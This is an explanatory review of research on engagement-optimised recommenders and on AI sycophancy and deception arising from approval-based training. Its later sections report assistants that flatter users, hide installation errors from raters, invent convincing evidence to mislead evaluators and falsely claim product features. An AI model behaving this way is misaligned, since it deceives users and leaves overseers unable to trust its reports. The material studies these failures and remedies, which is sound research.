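A recommender given both users' preferences and their weaknesses got users to finish about 77% of its videos, with an average reward to the user of about -2.4. Another recommender always showed the video that best matched the user's preferences. Users finished only about 46% of its videos, but their average reward was about +3. A third recommender was designed to get users to finish videos but was initially given only their preferences. Its recommendations were better for users at first, then got worse as it learned their weaknesses.

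The figures depend on the value Gorman and Armstrong assigned to users' other activities. If users had little else to do, getting them to finish more videos would benefit them more. The simulation is still a useful warning about learning from choices. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that learning people's values directly is better than learning their biases first and deducing the values from behaviour. But a system that has only choices to learn from needs some model of users' mistakes to work out what users want. That model is dangerous when the system is rewarded for engagement.

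### Creators who respond to the ranking

These models take the supply of videos as given, but creators also adapt to what a platform promotes. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier study creators who compete for recommendations through quality and through tricks such as sensational headlines. In a simple version of their model,

engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = quality - tricks/t + a

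creator's cost = quality + c × tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and a is what the user gets from content that took no effort. The number c is at least 0 and below 1, so tricks take less effort than quality. Being shown to a user is worth 1 to the creator. The platform recommends the item that would get the most engagement, excluding any with negative utility for the user, because the user wouldn't watch those.

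Suppose t and a are both 1 and tricks take no effort. A creator who puts no effort into quality can add 1 unit of tricks before the user's utility falls to 0, and a creator with a quality of 0.5 can add 1.5 units. Anyone who adds less than the maximum loses to a rival who adds it, so the user's utility is always 0. If the platform recommended items at random, neither quality nor tricks would affect a creator's chances, so creators would add neither and the user's utility would be 1.

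Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendations whenever all users have the same tolerance and *a* is positive. If *a* is 0 or negative, users get 0 under both.

The result can reverse when users differ. In a version based on the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, two groups differ in how much a video is worth relative to their time. Engagement ranking does better than random recommendations in a case where the groups are fairly similar, and worse in one where they are far apart. A likely reason is that tricks that use up all the benefit for one group still leave some for the more tolerant group, who also enjoy the quality that competition produces. When the groups are very different, creators can target each one separately and add as many tricks as that group will tolerate.

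Making tricks more costly can lower quality, because creators still need them to compete. In the example, a creator can provide a quality of up to 1 when tricks are free, but only up to 1/3 when c is 0.5, because they must also cover the cost of the tricks. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, which would save creators the cost of working out how to game them. Users in the example would be no better off, since free tricks would still reduce their utility to 0.

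Random recommendations look better in this model than they would on a real platform. Users in the model differ only in their tolerance for tricks, so a random item is never in the wrong language or about a sport they don't follow. On the other hand, they know what an item is worth before they watch it, so they never lose by watching, whereas real clickbait works because people find this out too late.

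### Comparing Twitter's ranking with what users say they want

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 US users of Twitter (now X) for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

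In this audit, each person judged both feeds at one point in time, and nobody was assigned to use one feed or the other. The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much each outcome varied within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference in the engagement-based feed |
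|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards an opposing political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing political group | -0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
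| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | -0.18 |

Users said they slightly preferred the engagement-based feed overall. But its political tweets were much angrier than those in the chronological feed, and users liked them less. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. People therefore spent more time with a feed that users said was only very slightly better overall, and worse for political tweets.

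Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored the roughly 20 tweets that each person had judged (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and -1 for "no") and kept each person's top ten. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-based feed, and they made readers happier.

However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from the new feed having fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell too, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed built on what people say they want may therefore show them more of what they already believe. Milli and colleagues found they could avoid this by using hostility to break ties between tweets a user rated equally. They also point out that half the tweets came from the engagement-based ranking, so there may have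 been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The audit also can't show how either feed would affect people over time. Field experiments are better suited to this, and Milli and colleagues describe two. Guess and colleagues (2023) changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts further down people's Twitter feeds, which didn't reduce how much users liked and shared posts. If that result holds up, a platform could show fewer of the posts that many users say they don't want and still keep most of its engagement.

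### Which kinds of engagement match users' values?

In a later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X's ranking with people's broader values, such as tradition, caring for others and independence. They collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024, used a language model to identify the values expressed in each post, and compared these with the values users said they held.

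Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (average correlation 0.30). But the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts correlated negatively with users' own (-0.15). The correlation was more negative for Democrats (-0.23) than for Republicans (-0.04), and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

The posts that people liked or reposted also tended to fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was close to zero (-0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and the ranking then shows them more such posts. The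 study is observational, so it can't establish this. It also has little data on replies, which made up only 6.8% of engagement, and the analysis covers just 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

### When a choice is better evidence than an answer

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose more than what they say. Milli and colleagues explain that answers may not predict behaviour, and that people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. People can also answer carelessly. Participants in the Twitter audit answered several questions about each of about 20 tweets, and although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, they can't rule out that others got tired.

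Other answers are sincere but aspirational. Suppose a woman tells a video service that she wants Spanish lessons, then watches comedy every evening. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may like the idea of learning Spanish much more than she would like the lessons. In the second case, a feed full of lessons would make her worse off. Gorman and Armstrong recount that Netflix once ran a prize competition based on customers' ratings of DVDs, but later found engagement, and eventually whether customers stayed, more useful than ratings for its business goals. This doesn't establish that viewers were better off, since a company can profit from temptation too.

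Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the identification problem either. Answering a survey is also behaviour, and inferring a preference from it requires an assumption about how people answer.

How much thought went into a signal may matter more than whether it was a choice or an answer. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, opening the app reflects what the user values, but watching one more video may not. Similarly, the accounts people followed on X matched their values much better than their replies did. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest paying attention to users who choose to use self-control tools, such as reminders to take a break. The service could offer the woman a setting that hides comedy on weekday evenings. If she sees comedy as a temptation, she has a reason to turn the setting on, just as Beth had a reason to take the longer route to the café. If she knows about the setting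 and never uses it, what she watches is probably a better guide to her values than what she said.

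## Why assistants trained on approval become too agreeable

An assistant's answer can also please users more than it helps them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or praised users when it should have corrected them or added a qualification. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

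### What went wrong with the GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. Some reflect whether a response is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of users and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

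Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a correction one point above a flattering response, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering response two points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the correction is ahead by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering response is ahead by 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

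Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test (a trial comparison with the existing version) seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and released the model, which it now calls the wrong decision. Its A/B tests judge a model by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to earn more thumbs-up ratings is likely to do well in these tests, whether or not its advice is good.

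OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model explicitly against sycophancy, and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. In the longer account, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B test results look good.

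In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes. The thumbs ratings are a plausible cause, especially as people tend to give them at friendly moments. But OpenAI describes no experiment in which it retrained the model without them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

### How training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training on human feedback can increase sycophancy even when every step works as designed. The paper considers prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and counts a response as sycophantic if it endorses that belief. An idealised version of RLHF follows the same rule as the image generators that retrain on users' picks, with β in place of the number of rounds. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(β × r), where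 r is the reward model's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here β measures how strongly training favours high scores, whereas in the Boltzmann model it measures how reliably people choose.

Suppose that before this training, the model agrees with a user's false belief with probability 0.3 and corrects it with probability 0.7. Suppose also that every agreeing response scores one point above every correction. With β equal to 1, each agreeing response gets e, or about 2.72, times the weight of a correction, and the new probability of agreement is

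0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) = 0.54

At β = 2 the weight is 7.39 and agreement reaches 0.76. At β = 3 it reaches 0.90.

The final rate of agreement depends heavily on how often the model agreed initially. If it has learned the subject well and agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward advantage raises agreement to just 7% at β = 2.

In practice, scores vary within each group of responses. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement rises whenever the average of exp(β × r) is higher among agreeing responses than among corrections. When β is small, agreement rises if agreeing responses have the higher average score. When β is large, a few very high-scoring responses can outweigh all the others. Say all agreeing responses score 1 and 99% of corrections score 0, but the remaining 1% of corrections, perhaps unusually tactful ones, score 3. Agreement then rises from 30% to 49% at β = 1, but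 falls to 39% at β = 2 and 9% at β = 3, where the high-scoring corrections make up most of the responses. If a few agreeing responses had exceptionally high scores instead, they would push agreement up.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training by generating several responses and returning the one with the highest score. In the original example, the user gets a correction only if every response is a correction. With four responses, the probability of agreement is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, the same as at β = 2.

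### How raters' preferences enter the reward

Training increases agreement with a false belief only if the reward model scores agreement above correction. The reward model learns these scores from people's comparisons of the two kinds of response. If raters pick the agreeing response 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of one point, as in the example. If they pick it only 55% of the time, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. Strong optimisation can still turn this slight preference into a large change in the model's behaviour. At β = 5, a gap of 0.2 raises agreement from 30% to 54%.

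Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias by averaging ln(P/(1 − P)) over all pairs of an agreeing response and a correction, where P is the probability that raters pick the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, agreeing responses get a higher average reward exactly when this measure is positive. They can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. For example, if raters pick nine in ten agreeing responses 60% of the time, but pick the tenth only 1% of the time because it is so grovelling, agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons but the measure is -0.09.

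Raters may favour responses that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. The second is more likely when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but didn't test, that training on such judgements produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' judgements. If they're right, this would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which come from the person who wrote the prompt.

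One test measured how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake, using factual questions to which the user adds a wrong guess, for example that muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct any mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the correcting responses scored higher on the rest. The figures were similar for three reward models of very different sizes.

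The researchers then generated several responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of responses increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

These results support the claim that rewarding agreement makes assistants more agreeable. They give weaker support to the claim that reward models learn to favour agreement from raters, because Shapira and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the responses. The preference for agreement could have come from raters or from errors in how the reward models learned. Responses written to support the user may also sound warmer or more confident, so the reward models may have scored the style rather than the agreement.

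### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty, λ (lambda), from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) among agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average among corrections. If the result is negative, no penalty is necessary. In the worked example λ is 1, which cancels the reward advantage and keeps agreement at 30%. Of all the models that agree no more than the original did, this one is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. In theory, then, the developer gives up as little as possible of whatever else the raters taught the model. The penalty does nothing about the 30% that was there before.

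To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know which of users' beliefs are false and to detect when a response endorses them. Detection is hard because a response can go along with a belief without stating it, by accepting how the user framed the question. A model in training may also learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but didn't test it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty when picking the best of several responses.

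### What people do after an assistant takes their side

Anyone can look up whether muscle turns into fat, but most personal advice has no established right answer to check it against. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore measured a broader kind of sycophancy: how often assistants endorse what users have done or plan to do. They tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama.

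On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. Another 2,000 requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, such as lying about when one had sent documents. Across all the data, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did.

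In an example from the study reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

Reddit users don't represent people in general, and the 51% figure covers only cases where they had already judged the poster to be in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues also checked their results against other human judges, including online workers, and still found that the models affirmed users too readily.

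They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum and read a response that either took their side or agreed with the community's verdict against them. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in an eight-turn chat with a model that was either sycophantic or critical. The table compares people's answers after sycophantic responses with their answers after critical ones.

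| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | -28% |
| Imagined dilemma, with advice said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | -21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | -10% |

The messages people wrote to the other person in the conflict also differed. Of those who had received the critical response, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one. A warmer tone did not significantly change these judgements. Neither did telling people that the advice came from an AI, although they then trusted it less.

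Participants rated the sycophantic responses 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". A system trained on these ratings would favor the sycophantic model, even though that model left people less willing to repair their relationships.

Because participants were randomly given one kind of response or the other, the experiments show that the response changed both their judgement and their ratings. But there was no neutral response for comparison, because people tended to read neutral responses as approval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than from flattery making them less so. In the live chats, nobody else judged who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments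 also measured people's intentions right after the conversation, not what they later did.

Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings they collected. Their results show that training on approval would reward sycophancy, but not that it made the 11 models sycophantic.

### How much do raters really prefer agreement?

Researchers at Anthropic concluded in 2024 that sycophancy was "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used three large collections of human judgements and found less support for the explanation than many people would expect.

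Agreement is often the right response, so the study counts it as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A language model rated how valid each claim was and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgment of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of human judges in 92% of the 299 examples checked.

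The table shows how often the response that people preferred was more agreeable than the alternative.

| Collection | Who judged | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
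| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third.

Much of this preference was reasonable. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. People's preferences when the user is wrong matter more, and these differed between collections. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable response (-2.3). As the stakes rose, the overall gap grew from 7.8 points to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

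These findings count against the idea that people simply like flattery and teach it to assistants, but human feedback can still contribute to the problem. Raters who favour agreement 55% of the time can produce a very agreeable model if training optimises strongly enough for their ratings. Reasonable preferences can also make a model too agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model that sees many valid claims may learn that agreement in general earns a reward, and then agree with users who are wrong.

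They didn't train any models on these collections, so they can't say how much sycophancy each would produce. The results also don't apply directly to the thumbs signal in the GPT-4o update, since people give thumbs on one response at a time and only when they feel like it. But the differences between the collections suggest a practical remedy, which is to check how raters respond to mistaken users in particular and rebalance the data before training.

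### User profiles and AI judges

Sycophancy can also arise without human raters. Developers often replace raters with a language model that scores responses against written criteria, and these criteria may reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

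They then trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria, and on a reversed set that rewarded the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases with the original criteria and 36.9% with the reversed ones. The 2.95-point gap had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10, as the theory of amplification predicts. But the researchers had picked these criteria because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Criteria they picked at random had effects in both directions.

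Telling the assistant about the user had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite sycophancy, each from an invented person, and gave them to 14 models. When a one-paragraph profile of that person came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the person's own profile from the message, the average increase fell to 3.87 points.

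This effect is more than twice as large as the one from the judges' criteria. It isn't directly comparable with the gaps in the human data, which measure people's preferences rather than a model's behavior. Each comparison changed only the text before the message, so the profiles themselves increased sycophancy, without any further training. The experiment doesn't explain why the models respond to profiles this way, though earlier training on approval could be the reason. The profiles and messages were artificial, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

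OpenAI also saw cases in which GPT-4o's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general. If it does, some of the personalisation that OpenAI promised after the rollback could work against the other fixes. A setting that lets users ask for blunt answers is probably safer than a profile of their existing beliefs.

### The cost of overcorrecting

Assistants differ widely in how sycophantic they are. When given no profile, the 14 models in the Meta study agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of test cases. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic used an automatic classifier that looked for such things as willingness to push back and praise in proportion to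 merit, so its figures aren't comparable with Meta's.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report released with the model, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. An assistant can overcorrect for sycophancy, which can harm more than its tone.

An assistant should change its answer when a user offers good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training against sycophancy interferes with this. In the experiments, a model first answers a question. If the answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note with evidence for the right one. The model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

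Ma and colleagues tested four models. Before any extra training, one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave up a right answer under pressure 70.5% of the time on average and corrected a wrong answer after seeing evidence 60.7% of the time. They then trained it on pairs of responses in which the better one kept the right answer. On a set of fact-checking questions, the training reduced how often the model gave in to pressure by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced how often the model accepted good evidence by 53.7 points. With 100 users in each situation, the training would prevent about 33 errors but leave about 54 more uncorrected.

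The same kind of training worked better on questions about obscure facts, where it cut yielding by 41.9 points and raised justified updating by 9.6. But three of the four models became worse at some form of justified updating on three of the four sets of questions. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, already yielded little to pressure, and the training didn't reduce its yielding on any set.

Training on both situations together worked better. On the fact-checking questions, it made Llama-3.1-8B yield 26.4 points less often and slightly improved its use of evidence. Every model still had a trade-off on at least one set of questions. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may be why it is hard to suppress one without the other. All four models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the two behaviours more easily.

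All four models were also less likely to correct themselves, by 7 to 15 points on average, when the same note appeared as the user's own claim. Training that teaches a model to discount users could make this worse.

The penalty Shapira and colleagues propose should in principle avoid much of this harm, because it applies only when the user's belief is false. But whoever labels the training data has to know when the user is wrong.

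## Ratings given without knowing the result, and systems that influence the rater

Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight usually rates the conversation before trying to board the plane. If the assistant says the booking went through, the rating depends on whether the person believes it. Telling raters more about the result would help here, but not if the system had changed what they approve of.

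### When the rater sees only part of the result

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) extends the usual model of RLHF to raters who can't see everything an assistant did. The rater sees only an observation, such as a log file, and considers what the assistant might have done to produce it. The observation's rated value is the average true value of these possibilities, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Raters choose between observations by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to these rated values. A reward model trained on their choices learns the rated value instead of the true one, so RLHF trains the assistant to maximise the rated value.

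In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs use a graphics card for calculations. The driver is worth 1 to the user. Installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose the user dislikes hidden failures enough to subtract another 1, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure was hidden when the log mentions only the driver.

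| What happened | What the log mentions | True value | Rated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stopped after the driver | Driver | 1 | -2 |
| CUDA failed and the assistant reported it | Driver, CUDA error | -4 | -4 |
| CUDA failed and the assistant hid it | Driver | -5 | -2 |
| CUDA installed | Driver, CUDA | 11 | 11 |

The rated value of -2 is the average of 1 and -5. Hiding the error is worse for the user than reporting it, yet it scores two points higher, so the user would prefer the log with the hidden error in about 88% of comparisons.

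If the installation works half the time, an assistant that reports errors is worth (11 - 4)/2 = 3.5 on average and one that hides them is worth 3. But the assistant that hides errors has a rated value of 4.5, so RLHF selects it, and the user loses 0.5 per task. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", which they define as behaviour that earns higher ratings than the best available behaviour and makes users overestimate the result by more. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend anything.

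Hiding errors no longer raises the assistant's rating once the user thinks there is more than a five-in-six chance that something failed when the log is silent. But suspicious users create the opposite problem, which Lang and colleagues call "overjustification". The assistant does something worse for the user to avoid being underrated.

Suppose the assistant is installing NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success is worth 5 to the user, failure is worth -1, and both are equally likely. By default the log mentions only errors, so it doesn't show a successful installation. The assistant can ask for a detailed log, but the extra text lowers the value of a successful installation by 1. A suspicious user who sees nothing about NumPy thinks there is only a 10% chance that it was installed.

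The default installation is worth (5 - 1)/2 = 2. But this user values a silent success at only 0.5, so the installation's rated value is (0.5 - 1)/2 = -0.25. With the detailed log, the true and rated values are both (4 - 1)/2 = 1.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to produce logs that the user doesn't want, which lowers the true value by 0.5 per task. A user who thinks silence means success 90% of the time would fare even worse, because doing nothing would have a rated value of 4.5 and the assistant would learn not to install NumPy at all.

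Lang and colleagues prove that if a given result always produces the same observation, any worse policy that RLHF favours over the best one must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Neither would occur if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaves, because they would then value silent logs correctly on average. Real users know much less, and the assistant's behaviour changes as it trains.

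### Correcting for what the rater believes

A developer who knows what raters see and believe can correct for this. The learning algorithm then looks for true values that would explain a rater's choices given those beliefs, rather than assuming that the rater liked the result. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four versions of the two examples. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, and ordinary RLHF found it in none.

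The exception was the CUDA example with the figures above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the algorithm can learn only an average value for the two cases from the rater's choices. It can fit every choice while greatly overvaluing success with errors suppressed, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. Lang and colleagues also attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicts the same ambiguity there.

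In practice, it would be hard to find out what each rater believes about thousands of lines of hidden activity. Small mistakes about those beliefs do little damage when there is no ambiguity, but large ones might do more. A simpler option is to pay for complete inspections of some results and combine them with cheaper ratings of the rest.

### Wrong answers that pass human checks

People can also miss errors even when they have everything they need to find them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training makes such oversights more common in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could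 run their own tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: people's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
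| Reading: comparisons from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

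Evaluators were just as careful with the trained models' outputs, but those outputs were harder to check. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. In one case, the evaluator cited statistics the model had invented as a reason for agreeing with it. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so people had to rely on tests. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests.

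The programming result is partly a consequence of the reward, which trained the model to pass simple tests. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reading results are stronger evidence against ordinary RLHF, since both reward models learned from real human judgements. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the problem.

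This is an early result from models with 7 billion parameters, and it covers only two tasks. The error rates don't measure how often today's assistants mislead people, or how well people would do with more time. But the experiment used real evaluators, and the effect appeared even though no one set out to train a misleading model.

The experiment also casts doubt on detecting the problem with probes, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. A probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but a similar probe did little better than guessing on the programming model from this experiment.

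### Letting raters see a simulated outcome first

Raters could judge advice more accurately if they waited to see how it turned out, but this can take a long time, and bad advice could harm them in the meantime. In *RLHS* (short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the outcome instead. After a user has talked to the assistant and made a decision, a language model predicts what happens next, and the rater sees this prediction before rating the advice.

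In the main test, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot knows the products' features and the customer doesn't. If the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, buying one without it scores -1 and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable one scores the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scores 0.67.

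A larger language model played the customer during training. When this simulated customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1. But the average value of the customer's decisions fell to -0.71, much worse than if the customer had never bought anything. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customer rated the chatbot after seeing a simulated outcome, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the average value of the decisions was 0.18. In the same example, this chatbot said that none of the televisions was suitable.

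Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Immediately after deciding, people gave an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 to the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the one trained with simulated outcomes. After buyers found out whether the product met their requirement, the first chatbot's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. People's decisions were worth -0.16 with the first chatbot and 0.43 with the second. Based on whether buyers would return the product, 64% of people regretted their decision with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

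A company that collected ratings only at the end of the conversation would have judged the two chatbots equally good. But the participants were shopping for imaginary products with assigned requirements, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real shoppers get bad advice.

The method can work even when the simulation makes mistakes. As long as the simulator doesn't see what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome by making false claims about a product. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own smaller, less accurate model, the average value of decisions fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

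Consistent mistakes by the simulator could still do harm. If it always overestimates how long cheap laptops last, the chatbot can earn higher ratings by steering people towards them. Customers would then end up with the wrong laptops, even though the chatbot would have no incentive to lie. The risk is probably small when the outcome depends on whether a product has a listed feature, and larger for advice about a career or an illness, where the outcome depends on many later events. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need more elaborate simulations.

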